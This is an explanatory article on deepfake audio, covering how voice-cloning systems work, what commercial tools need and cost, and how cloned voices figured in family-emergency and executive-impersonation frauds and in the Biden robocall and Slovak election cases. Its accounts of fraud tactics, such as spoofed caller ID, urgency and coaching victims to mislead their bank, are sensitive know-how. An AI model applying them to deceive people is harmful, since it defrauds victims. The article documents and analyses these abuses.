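# Deepfake audio in fraud and politics, and the case for demonstrating it to the public

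## How a voice is copied

Deepfake audio is speech that someone has generated or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) and presents as a real person's words. Criminals use it to steal money, and others use it to fake statements by politicians. The same software narrates audiobooks, dubs films and restores a voice to people who can no longer speak, and anyone can buy much of it. Since 2017, developers, journalists and officials have also demonstrated voice copying in public. They argue that people who know a voice can be copied will stop treating a recording as proof. The strength of that argument depends partly on how little speech the software needs and how few traces it leaves.

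A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. It can be made with text-to-speech software, which turns text typed by the operator into spoken audio, or voice conversion software, which makes the operator's recorded or live speech sound like another person. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) uses "voice cloning" only for text-to-speech that copies a given speaker, but the term ordinarily covers both methods. A clone need not deceive anyone. For example, if an author has software read her book aloud in her own voice, the result is a clone but not a deepfake.

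### From many voices to one

For decades, speech software stitched sentences together from recorded fragments. Siri and Alexa still worked this way in 2017, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, and each new voice required new recordings of every word the device might need, so nobody could copy a stranger's voice with this method. Later software used statistical models of speech instead of fragments, but it averaged away much of the variation in a voice and sounded flat. In 2016 the London laboratory DeepMind published WaveNet, a neural network that generated the sound wave itself, sample by sample, and sounded closer to human speech than Google's best earlier system.

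Developers first train a modern cloning system on transcribed recordings of many people other than the one whose voice will be cloned. BASE TTS, a large research system from 2024, was trained on more than 100,000 hours of speech. In a typical design, one component turns text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An acoustic model then uses the phonemes to predict a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound carries at each frequency from one moment to the next. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Training repeatedly compares the prediction with the real recording and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the difference.

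Most of what the model learns this way is common to many speakers. The difference between "s" and "sh" is much the same from speaker to speaker, and so is the fall in pitch at the end of a statement. "Different voices share a lot of information," Alexandre de Brébisson, a co-founder of the Montreal start-up Lyrebird, told Scientific American. Once a model has learned what voices share, it only has to learn what is distinctive about a new speaker, and a short recording can supply much of that.

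A separate network, the speaker encoder, processes the target's voice. Developers train it to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, a task in which the words are irrelevant and only the constant features of a speaker help. The encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for two clips of the same person and dissimilar for clips of different people. It needs only a few seconds of speech, even from someone who was not in its training data.

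To produce the clone, the acoustic model takes the new text and the embedding as input and predicts how that voice would read the text. Engineers call this conditioning. The embedding changes the output without changing the model's parameters. Because the new embedding lies among the many used in training, the system can generate sentences the person never spoke, including sounds that never occurred in the sample.

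A slower method is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the target's speech and so changes its parameters. *Voice cloning*, a technical page from ElevenLabs, a company that sells clones, describes both methods. Its "instant" clones use conditioning, while its "professional" clones use fine-tuning on about 30 minutes of speech. ElevenLabs rates the fine-tuned clones as substantially better, especially across different emotions and styles of speaking.

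### Tokens, noise and conversion

Current systems differ mainly in how they generate the sound. One family borrows the method behind chatbots. An audio codec, a kind of compression program, cuts speech into very short slices and replaces each with entries from a fixed codebook, so that a recording becomes a string of tokens, rather as a sentence is a string of words. A language model then learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. If $c_1,\dots,c_T$ are the tokens of the new speech, $y$ is the text and $s$ is the sample of the target's voice, the model works with

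$$p(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid y,s)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},y,s)$$

and picks the tokens one after another. The sample acts as a prompt, and the model carries on in the voice with which the prompt began. Microsoft's VALL-E cloned unfamiliar speakers this way in 2023 from a few seconds of audio. The method can copy too much: a noisy prompt, Sun and colleagues warn, may carry its background into the new speech.

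Diffusion models learn to remove random noise that developers add to real speech during training. To generate a new clip, a model starts with pure noise and removes it in a series of steps, each guided by the text and the voice sample, until speech remains. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes this process in Voice Engine, the company's cloning model, which needs no fine-tuning for a new speaker. Diffusion produces very natural speech, but every step takes computing time, so developers have worked on versions that need fewer steps. Some systems combine diffusion with other methods, such as XTTS, which clones voices across 16 languages and pairs a language model with a diffusion decoder.

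Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One component extracts what the source speaker said, removing as much of the speaker's identity as possible, and another tracks the pitch. The system combines both with the target's embedding, and a vocoder produces the audio. Early versions needed recordings of both people reading the same sentences. AutoVC, in 2019, removed that requirement and could convert speech into voices absent from its training data. The result still depends heavily on the source speaker, who supplies the pauses, the phrasing and often the accent.

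Live conversion lets a caller talk normally on the telephone while the person at the other end hears someone else's voice. A caller with a stock of prepared clips cannot answer an unexpected question, and one who types each reply leaves a silence before it. Keeping the delay short is difficult because the software has to convert each fragment before the caller has finished the sentence, and Sun and colleagues still count delay among the open problems of voice conversion. In 2017 Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought convincing real-time copying was a few years away.

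Text-to-speech has since become fast enough to offer a second route. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) report in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* that the quick version of ElevenLabs' newest model takes a median of about 150 milliseconds to begin speaking. This excludes the time another program needs to recognise what the other person said and compose an answer. Even so, a chatbot connected to such a model can hold a conversation in a cloned voice without a human speaker. xAI and OpenAI also let customers use cloned voices in live conversation.

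### From twenty minutes to fifteen seconds

In November 2016 Adobe demonstrated a prototype called VoCo, which needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to copy their voice. Adobe never released it. In 2017 Lyrebird presented a system that needed one minute, and demonstrated it with an invented conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. Baumann pointed to a buzzing noise and a faint robotic quality in the result, and to the lack of the breaths and lip sounds that are common in ordinary speech.

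In 2020 a free website called 15.ai began generating lines in the voices of fictional characters. Its creator said 15 seconds of speech was enough to clone a voice. In 2024 OpenAI gave the same figure for Voice Engine, a model it had first developed in late 2022. By June 2024 OpenAI had let only a small group of partners make custom voices with it.

These numbers are rough. Each is a developer's own statement of how much audio was enough for the quality expected at the time, and they don't come from a common test. The 15-second clones of 2024 were also better than the one-minute clones of 2017, so if anything the comparison understates the progress.

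The shorter sample also means that more people can be copied. Twenty minutes of clear speech has always been available from politicians, actors and podcasters, but a large part of the population has fifteen seconds in a voicemail greeting or a holiday video.

### What the products of late 2026 need and cost

Since 2024 the stated minimum has fallen only a little further. Price and access have changed more.

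ElevenLabs can make an instant clone from samples totaling 10 seconds, though it recommends one to two minutes. For a professional clone, it recommends 30 to 180 minutes. In November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* listed instant cloning in a $6-a-month plan that included about half an hour of generated speech, and professional cloning from $22 a month. The newest model works in more than 90 languages, and a voice recorded in one can speak the others.

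xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched its own cloning feature on 1 May 2026, the date of the company post that LatestLY's *xAI Voice Cloning API Launched* reproduced. On the launch page, xAI's *Custom Voices*, the company offered a finished voice in under two minutes from about a minute of natural speech, at no charge beyond its usual speech prices. Its developer documentation, also titled xAI's *Custom Voices* and last updated on 15 October 2026, sets no minimum length and a maximum of 120 seconds. xAI advises at least 90 seconds and cautions that clips under 30 may lack detail. A customer can create 30 voices free. The feature is open only in the United States, and there not in Illinois. xAI gives no reason for the exception, but Illinois has an unusually strict law on biometric data, voiceprints included.

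Google's instant custom voice, part of Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*, works from up to 10 seconds of reference audio, while its Gemini 3.8 TTS, released in September 2026, takes 30 seconds (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). OpenAI, the most restrictive of the four companies, offers cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales staff. It asks for 10 to 60 seconds of audio, including at least five seconds of speech. All four companies check in some way that the speaker has consented.

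A company can refuse to serve a customer, but it can't control who uses a model that people download and run themselves. The programmer Simon Willison tried Qwen3-TTS, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He recorded himself reading one page of his website and had the model read a different text in his voice. He concluded that anyone with a graphics processor and a few gigabytes of memory, or just a web browser, can now clone a voice. For planning purposes, voice cloning can therefore be treated as free.

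The advertised minimum, such as ten seconds, is only the shortest recording the software will accept. Makers that give advice on quality tend to recommend a longer recording, made in a quiet room with a decent microphone. xAI warns that the cloned voice will reproduce echo, fan noise and even compression artefacts from the recording. A clip taken from social media will often have all of these.

### What a clone still gets wrong

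A clone can sound thoroughly human but lose some of what was peculiar to one person, because training that minimises average error pulls the output towards the average speaker. Sun and colleagues list creaky or breathy phonation and drawn-out syllables at the end of a phrase among the habits that few systems model explicitly. Accents can also go wrong. Text-to-speech may pronounce common words consistently but give a rare one an irregular accent. Voice conversion usually transfers the target's timbre and average speech melody, but not reliably the accent.

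The survey also covers a 2025 experiment on a small detail of speech. The pitch of a vowel shifts slightly depending on the consonant before it, because of what the larynx does to produce that consonant. Text-to-speech models reproduced the shift in frequent words but not in rare or unseen ones, which suggests that they had memorised how familiar words sound rather than learned the underlying pattern. Few people would notice the missing shift by ear, especially over the telephone, but it is more useful to a forensic phonetician.

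ElevenLabs says that an instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when it has to express strong emotion. This could matter a lot to a scammer who has a calm sample but wants the voice to sound frightened.

It is hard to say how much of this remains in the newest products, because the experiments in the survey date from 2025 or earlier and makers have since worked on exactly these faults. Users of Eleven v4 can now add some of the breaths and mouth noises that Baumann found missing in 2017, by writing a laugh or a yawn into the script. Staniszewski and Dabkowski also report that about 75% of listeners preferred the model in blind tests, but those tests compared it with rival models, and listeners may prefer a voice that is not a faithful copy. The model also changes the speaker's accent by design. When it speaks a language other than that of the sample, it adopts a native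 accent, so a clone made from a German executive's German speeches will speak English like a native, even if the executive does not.

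## Cloned voices in fraud

Criminals posed as relatives in trouble and as company bosses long before they could copy a voice. In the family version, often called the grandparent scam, the caller pretends to be a grandchild who has had an accident or is in jail and needs money at once. In the company version, someone posing as a senior executive orders an employee to make an urgent payment. Voice cloning gives these callers better proof of identity. Most families rely on voice alone to identify a relative on the telephone, so a caller with the right voice passes their only check.

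The part that uses the cloned voice may be over within a minute. For the rest of the fraud, the scammers work to keep the victim from checking the story and to get the money somewhere no bank can easily recover it.

### A daughter's voice in Florida

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Dover, Florida, answered the phone and heard what she believed was her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. "It was her crying voice, she was hysterical," Brightwell said in FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*.

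The caller also said the police had taken her phone, which gave Brightwell a reason not to try her daughter's own number. It would also have explained an unfamiliar number on the screen. FOX 13 reports that the call came from a different number, but according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter's voice* (2025), the number looked like her daughter's. If WFLA is right, the criminals had probably faked the caller ID, which gave Brightwell another reason to believe the caller was her daughter.

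A man then took over the call, said he was the daughter's lawyer, and told Brightwell that her daughter was in custody and needed $15,000 in cash for bail. Brightwell could have tested her daughter with a question about the family, but she had no way to test a lawyer she had never met. A lawyer could also plausibly ask for a specific sum and give instructions, which would sound odd from a hysterical daughter. The daughter's voice, if it was cloned, had to be convincing for only a few sentences, and sobbing could hide its flaws.

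The voice can play an even smaller part. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a call to Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, from a man who claimed that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He did the talking himself and played only a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. Del Mastro wired him $5,400. She discovered the fraud when her daughter did not appear at the agreed pick-up spot and then answered her phone at work.

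The supposed lawyer in Florida told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying it could affect her daughter's credit. A bank clerk might have recognised the scam, and was probably the only outsider she would meet before handing over the cash. Brightwell put the money in a box, as instructed, and gave it to a driver who came to her house.

The criminals then called again and said that the unborn child had died and that the family would agree not to sue in exchange for another $30,000. By then Brightwell's grandson was on the phone with a family friend. The friend called Brightwell with her real daughter, who was still at work, on the line.

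Hillsborough County detectives had few leads. The bank's records would show only that Brightwell had withdrawn her own money, and no bank can recall cash from a courier. Phone records might lead to a number, but a criminal can fake or discard one. A bank transfer can sometimes be stopped, and the FBI has a team for this purpose, but it depends on victims reporting quickly. A victim who believes she has just rescued her daughter doesn't know she has been defrauded.

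### Orders from the boss

In a company, a familiar voice conveys authority as well as identity. Employees who make payments are used to following instructions from their superiors, and they know that some deals are confidential. A request to act quickly and tell no one can therefore sound routine to them, though it might seem strange coming from a relative.

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 ($243,000) sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and paid. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, gave this account in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), but the insurer did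 not name the companies.

The criminals called twice more. First they said the parent company had sent a reimbursement. Later that day, again in the boss's voice, they asked for a second payment. The executive refused because the reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. He does not seem to have noticed anything wrong with the voice. By then the criminals were moving the first payment from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere.

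The best-known company case is much larger and also involved video. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that he joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. The transfers totalled about US$25.6 million.

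The police concluded that the criminals had prepared the conference in advance instead of impersonating the executives live. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, the security secretary's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, they used public video and audio of the finance chief. There was no real interaction, so the criminals had to keep the employee from asking questions. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, the fake finance chief spent most of the meeting giving orders and then ended it in a hurry. The criminals sent further payment instructions by instant message.

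The fraudsters therefore needed the audio and video for only one meeting, after which text was enough. Posing as a chief financial officer also made up for a technical weakness, since few employees interrupt someone of that rank. The same method apparently worked again that May, when an employee of a trading company sat through a fake conference of nearly 30 minutes and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million.

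### A cloned voice and a small bet

Such cases can't show how much the voice contributed. Nobody knows whether Brightwell would have paid if the sobbing had sounded less like her daughter. An experiment can change the voice and keep everything else the same. Schanke, Burtch and Ray did this with 1,118 people from the United States and Canada in *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (2022). They later published a version of the work as *Digital Lyrebirds* (2024).

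They used an investment game, in which a player decides whether to entrust money to a partner who may keep it. Eyal Zamir gives the stakes in a review of *Digital Lyrebirds* for the legal journal Jotwell. The participant starts with $1.25 and can keep it or send it to the partner. A selfish partner takes $3.50 and leaves the participant with nothing. A cooperative one rolls a die, and the participant gets $3.50 unless it shows a one. If *p* is the chance, in the participant's estimation, that the partner will roll, then sending the money pays better on average when

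$$p\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 3.50 > 1.25,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{3}{7}\approx 0.43$$

So sending the money is a measure of trust, and the sums at risk are real but very small. The partner was in fact always a computer program, and in the 2022 experiment it always rolled the die.

Before the game, each participant called a telephone number and read out a consent statement. For some participants, a server used this recording to clone their voice, and they heard the partner's message, usually a promise to roll the die, in that cloned voice. Others heard it in a standard male computer voice, read it as text or received no message. The researchers also told some participants that their partner was an AI. They told this to nobody who read the message as text, so there were seven groups.

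Across all groups, 75.4% of participants sent the money. The highest proportion, 89.5%, was among the 115 people who heard their own cloned voice and knew that their partner was an AI. This was significantly higher than in the groups with the standard voice or no message, although the evidence was weaker after correcting for the number of comparisons. The notice alone made no detectable difference, with about 75% sending the money whether or not they saw it. *Digital Lyrebirds*, which compared a clone of the participant's own voice with a randomly chosen voice, also found more trust in the clone and no evidence that disclosure reduced the effect.

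Schanke and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 666 people, to find the reason. Every participant knew that the partner was an AI and heard either their own cloned voice, the standard voice or a random one. The researchers compared the generated speech with the participant's own on four acoustic measures, including pitch and small irregularities in vocal cord vibration. The closer the match, the more likely the participant was to trust the partner. They attribute this to people's well-documented tendency to like those who resemble them.

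This is limited evidence about fraud, because the clone copied the participant's own voice, not that of a daughter or a boss, and liking a voice that resembles one's own is different from recognising a relative. The clone also did no better than the written message. The standard computer voice may have put people off, and the clone may merely have avoided that effect. But with just over a hundred people in most groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage over text.

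The result on disclosure is more relevant, but Zamir points out that participants learned only that the partner was a bot, not that it was imitating their voice. Knowing this might have changed their decision. They also had no particular reason to expect a crime. The experiments do establish that the sound of a voice can change what people do with their money even when they know that no human is speaking. The effect may well have grown since. The 2022 clones were rough because the researchers made them from telephone recordings, and *Digital Lyrebirds* found a stronger effect with clearer audio.

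### What the FBI counts

No agency publishes a count of frauds that used a cloned voice. The nearest official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the website where people in the United States report online crime, received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. The FBI's tables for older victims have no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so they can't show a trend.

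| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
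| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints mentioning AI | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The table omits some of the FBI's categories, including personal data breaches, with AI-linked losses of $18.8 million, and phishing, with $10.3 million. Even all the categories together add up to only about $799 million, which is less than the FBI's overall total.

About 70% of this money went to investment scams, which have little in common with calls like the one to Brightwell. In these scams, criminals use AI to write thousands of different conversations, or to make videos of celebrities endorsing a fake opportunity. Some of those videos contain cloned voices, but the FBI does not say how many. Nearly three quarters of the losses were in complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency, which, like cash, is hard to get back once sent.

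The FBI puts AI-linked losses from distress scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. This is less than 1% of the $893 million, and about 330 times Brightwell's loss. The Arup case most resembles business email compromise, the FBI's term for frauds that divert company payments. Here too, cloning is only one of several methods, and criminals may use AI just to write the emails. The total depends heavily on a few large thefts. Arup alone lost almost as much as all the businesses in the FBI's AI-linked figure for 2025.

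These numbers can be too low for two reasons. First, many victims never complain to the FBI. AARP, the American organisation for older people, notes that fraud is often underreported, and embarrassment is an obvious cause. Other victims report the fraud elsewhere. Brightwell's case went to the county sheriff, and would be in the FBI's total only if someone also filed it with IC3. Second, victims may not know that AI was used, and those who still believe an accomplice imitated the voice have no reason to mention it.

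The FBI similarly concludes that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud in 2025, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $632 million. The bureau's conclusion is plausible, but the gap doesn't prove it, because some of the other scams may have used no AI.

The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it contains a reference to artificial intelligence, so the $893 million total isn't a reliable minimum either. It could include losses to a fake AI trading program, or to a human impersonator whom the victim mistook for a voice clone. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, but the FBI's label means only that a complaint mentions AI.

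Surveys and company statistics often suggest a much larger problem. *New Report*, from the industry newsletter Synthedia, estimates that over 11 million people know someone whose face or voice has been copied without consent. This figure counts acquaintances of victims, so if 50 people have heard about each case, it corresponds to 220,000 cases. It also includes copies made for jokes or pornography, and relies on what respondents have heard from others. Companies that sell detection software have a further reason to publish alarming figures, and they can choose the question, the sample and the definition of an attack.

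Growth figures are also hard to judge without a starting number, because a tenfold rise can mean ten cases instead of one. In 2024, a Hong Kong legislator asked the government about a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there within a year. The police had received three deepfake cases since the start of 2023, one of which involved swapped faces in loan applications. The police surely missed some cases, and the study may have counted something else, such as attempts blocked by a company's identity check.

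### Proving that a clone was used

The same uncertainty affects individual cases. A victim has usually heard only a few sentences over the telephone, while in great distress, and has no recording. If she thought she heard her daughter and then learns that her daughter was at work, she has to explain why she was so sure. A cloned voice is now one familiar explanation.

Brightwell has no doubt that she heard her daughter. "I know my daughter's cry," she told WFLA, and her family believes that criminals took the voice from videos on Facebook or another social network. A good clone could produce that certainty. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. But a stranger's sobbing might have produced it too, since crying distorts a voice and Brightwell heard it together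 with a story about her daughter. The grandparent scam worked this way for years. ElevenLabs also warns customers that a clone made from calm speech has difficulty with strong emotion, so social media clips would not necessarily yield a convincing cry.

FOX 13 reported that detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, but the headlines presented it as fact and the claim entered the statistics. *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, justifies the classification by citing a news article that explicitly described the voice as AI-cloned. The article got that claim from the family. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell*, by contrast, says only that the voice was "purportedly" cloned. Incident counts based on press reports therefore partly reflect what victims believe.

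The evidence in the 2019 case is not much better. Kirsch thought that the criminals had used commercial software, and he tried one such product on his own voice and found the result realistic. His test showed only that a clone was possible. A skilled human mimic would also copy an accent and speech melody. The caller held a conversation at a time when convincing live cloning was still difficult, and The Wall Street Journal noted that it was unclear how the attackers had responded to the victim's questions. The police closed their investigation and, according to Kirsch, investigators identified no suspects, so they probably had no seized computer to search for the software. The public evidence doesn't establish that this was the first fraud with a cloned voice, as it is often called, though it may have been.

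Arup is the strongest of these cases. The police investigated the conference and identified the kind of material the criminals had used to make it, and the company said that "fake voices and images were used", as Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports. A human mimic might have supplied a voice, but could hardly have supplied several colleagues' faces. Even here, the public has only the conclusions of the police and the company, not the recording.

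To establish whether a voice was cloned, investigators would need the audio, the criminals' files or their account with a cloning service. They will seldom get any of these from a family-emergency call. The distinction makes little difference to the victim, who has lost the money either way, but it matters more to anyone measuring the effect of publicity about cloning. As more people learn that a voice can be copied, more victims will suspect a clone and mention AI when they complain, so the official figures could rise even if criminals used the technology no more often than before.

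## Fake recordings in politics

People who fake political recordings want many people to hear them, so copies survive, whereas victims of telephone fraud rarely have a recording of the call. Investigators can therefore usually establish that a political recording is fake, and sometimes who made it. It is much harder to establish whether it changed anyone's vote. A recording can reach thousands of voters without convincing them, and those it convinces may still vote as they had planned. Claims that a deepfake swung an election often treat the size of its audience as proof that it changed the result.

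Audio suits this kind of deception partly because it needs no picture, or at most a photograph, whereas a fake video needs a moving face with lips that match the words. A fake recording can also pass for a leaked telephone call. Listeners expect a leaked call to sound muffled, which hides the flaws of a cloned voice, and they don't expect other evidence of a supposedly private conversation. The politician can deny the conversation but can hardly prove that it never happened. A recording released a day or two before a vote only has to remain credible until the polls close.

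### The Biden robocall

On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democratic voters began to receive robocalls, automated calls that played a recorded message in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The voice complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats to take part in the Republican primary and called this "a bunch of malarkey", a favourite phrase of Biden's. The message also said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This falsely implied that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November.

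Steve Kramer, a political consultant who says he has handled campaigns for 59 members of Congress, wrote the script. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, reconstructed the operation from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), he emailed the script to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician he knew, at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. Carpenter used ElevenLabs' software to make them, and Kramer's father sent Carpenter $150.

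Kramer also faked the caller ID, using the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party (Fortune, 2024). A dispute over the date of the primary had kept Biden off the ballot, and Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found her number in a campaign finance filing. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a call from within the state.

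By 7:12 that evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls, according to the FCC. Barrington and colleagues mention an estimate of tens of thousands of recipients, but the FCC took its figure from the records of the company whose equipment placed the calls. That figure includes calls that went to answering machines, so fewer people may have listened to the message.

Some recipients believed the call. Confused voters began calling Sullivan within minutes, and one woman told her that she had received a call from President Biden and wanted to come off the list. But three voters who later sued Kramer had realised that the caller was not Biden, and all three voted. They are not a representative sample, since people who sue over a robocall probably follow politics closely. The White House confirmed on Monday, a day before the vote, that the recording was fake.

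Biden won the primary on write-in votes, so the call did not change the winner. It may have kept some people at home, but the sources do not measure its effect on turnout.

Kramer later said he had meant to alert the public to the dangers of AI. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year," according to Ramer's (2025) report from his trial, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. He also compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws. But a public demonstration tells the audience that the voice is fake, whereas Kramer tried to hide his part in the calls. He sent Carpenter a link to a news story about them and wrote "shhhhhhh". Carpenter said Kramer had also asked him to delete their emails. Kramer took responsibility a month after the primary, and only after Carpenter had told NBC News about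 the job.

### What the law punished

The FCC responded quickly with a *Declaratory Ruling* (2024), released on 8 February, which confirmed that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act's restrictions on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover voices generated by AI. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that such calls remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, although headlines described the ruling as a ban. The caller generally needs the recipient's prior consent to make such a call to a home. Kramer's message was a recording, so the act would have applied to it even if a human mimic had supplied the voice.

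In September 2024, the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false telephone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the content of the call, and the FCC used the cloned voice only as evidence of that intent. It verified 3,000 of the calls, fined him $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the offence was grave. Lingo Telecom, which had put some of the calls onto the telephone network, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

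New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted arranging the calls, but his lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he had impersonated no candidate because the message did not contain Biden's name and Biden had not declared himself a candidate in the primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts. Because these arguments depended on the primary's odd status, the acquittal is weak evidence of how a jury would treat the same call before an ordinary election.

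Kramer lost the civil case, which the League of Women Voters, an organisation that encourages people to vote, had brought together with the three voters. He never responded to the suit, so the court took the factual allegations as true. In November 2025 it awarded each voter $7,500 and barred him from running similar schemes anywhere in the country. The order covers deceptive robocalls that intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, according to *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a case page from Free Speech For People, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

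The decision is a fairly weak precedent because nobody argued the other side at the end, although a League official called it a "critical precedent". In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which courts disagree. The company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. By December 2025, Kramer, who planned the calls, had told reporters that he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

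### A fake conversation in Slovakia

The best-known claim that deepfake audio decided an election concerns the Slovak parliamentary vote of 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a recording appeared online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the well-known journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. The recording circulated as a video with a still image of the two and subtitles, which the forger had added because the sound was so poor. In The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election*, Tódová said she had at first dismissed it, "thinking no one could possibly believe it". In another fake from the same week, Šimečka's party appeared to be planning to raise beer prices by 70 to 100%.

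*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the recording spread. Someone created the file after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a private account whose owner remains unknown. At about three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook, where his posts received some 50,000 views. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency AFP, put the total at more than 100,000 views, with another 30,000 from a post on Instagram. These figures omit chain emails and private messages, and one person can account for several views.

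Rebuttals of the recording came quickly, even though Slovak law requires the media and politicians to stay silent about the election for the last 48 hours before voting. Šimečka denounced the recording at once, as did Tódová's newspaper, and the police published a warning about an hour after Marček's post. AFP's fact-check appeared shortly before 10 p.m., and Facebook marked the video as false the same day. Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023) notes that the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner, covered faked video but not faked audio. It also repeats a common view that the required silence made the fake difficult to debunk widely. The silence probably did keep the denial from reaching people who would have heard it on television.

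Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. A week later, *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (The Times, 2023) raised a question that many other journalists took up. One reason for suspicion was that Šimečka had led in the exit polls.

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) write that the exit polls probably understated Fico's support because his distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. The recording also can't explain a gap between the exit polls and the count, because exit pollsters question people who have already voted, and their answers would reflect any effect it had on their votes.

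De Nadal and Jančárik also point to causes that long predate the recording. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, many felt close to Russia, and websites had spread pro-Kremlin stories for over a decade. More than half of the population believed false stories about election manipulation. People with these views were probably more likely to believe the recording, but many of them would have voted for Fico anyway.

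This makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves warn against dismissing the recording, because nobody can tell how widely it spread in private messages and because prominent politicians had shared it. An opposing essay, *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, argues that the recording brought disenchanted voters to the polls, but describes its analysis as speculative. Settling the matter would require comparing the votes of people who heard the recording with those of similar people who did not, and neither side had that data.

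### Impostors among officials

Some political voice cloning targets officials rather than voters. In May 2025 the FBI warned that, since April, impostors had posed as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were themselves current or former officials. The impostors tried to win their trust and then get into their personal accounts, for example by sending a link that supposedly moved the conversation to another messaging service. Access to one official's account would give the impostors the names and numbers of further targets.

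In June 2025, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people on the messaging service Signal, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable, which became public in July, and an official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed.

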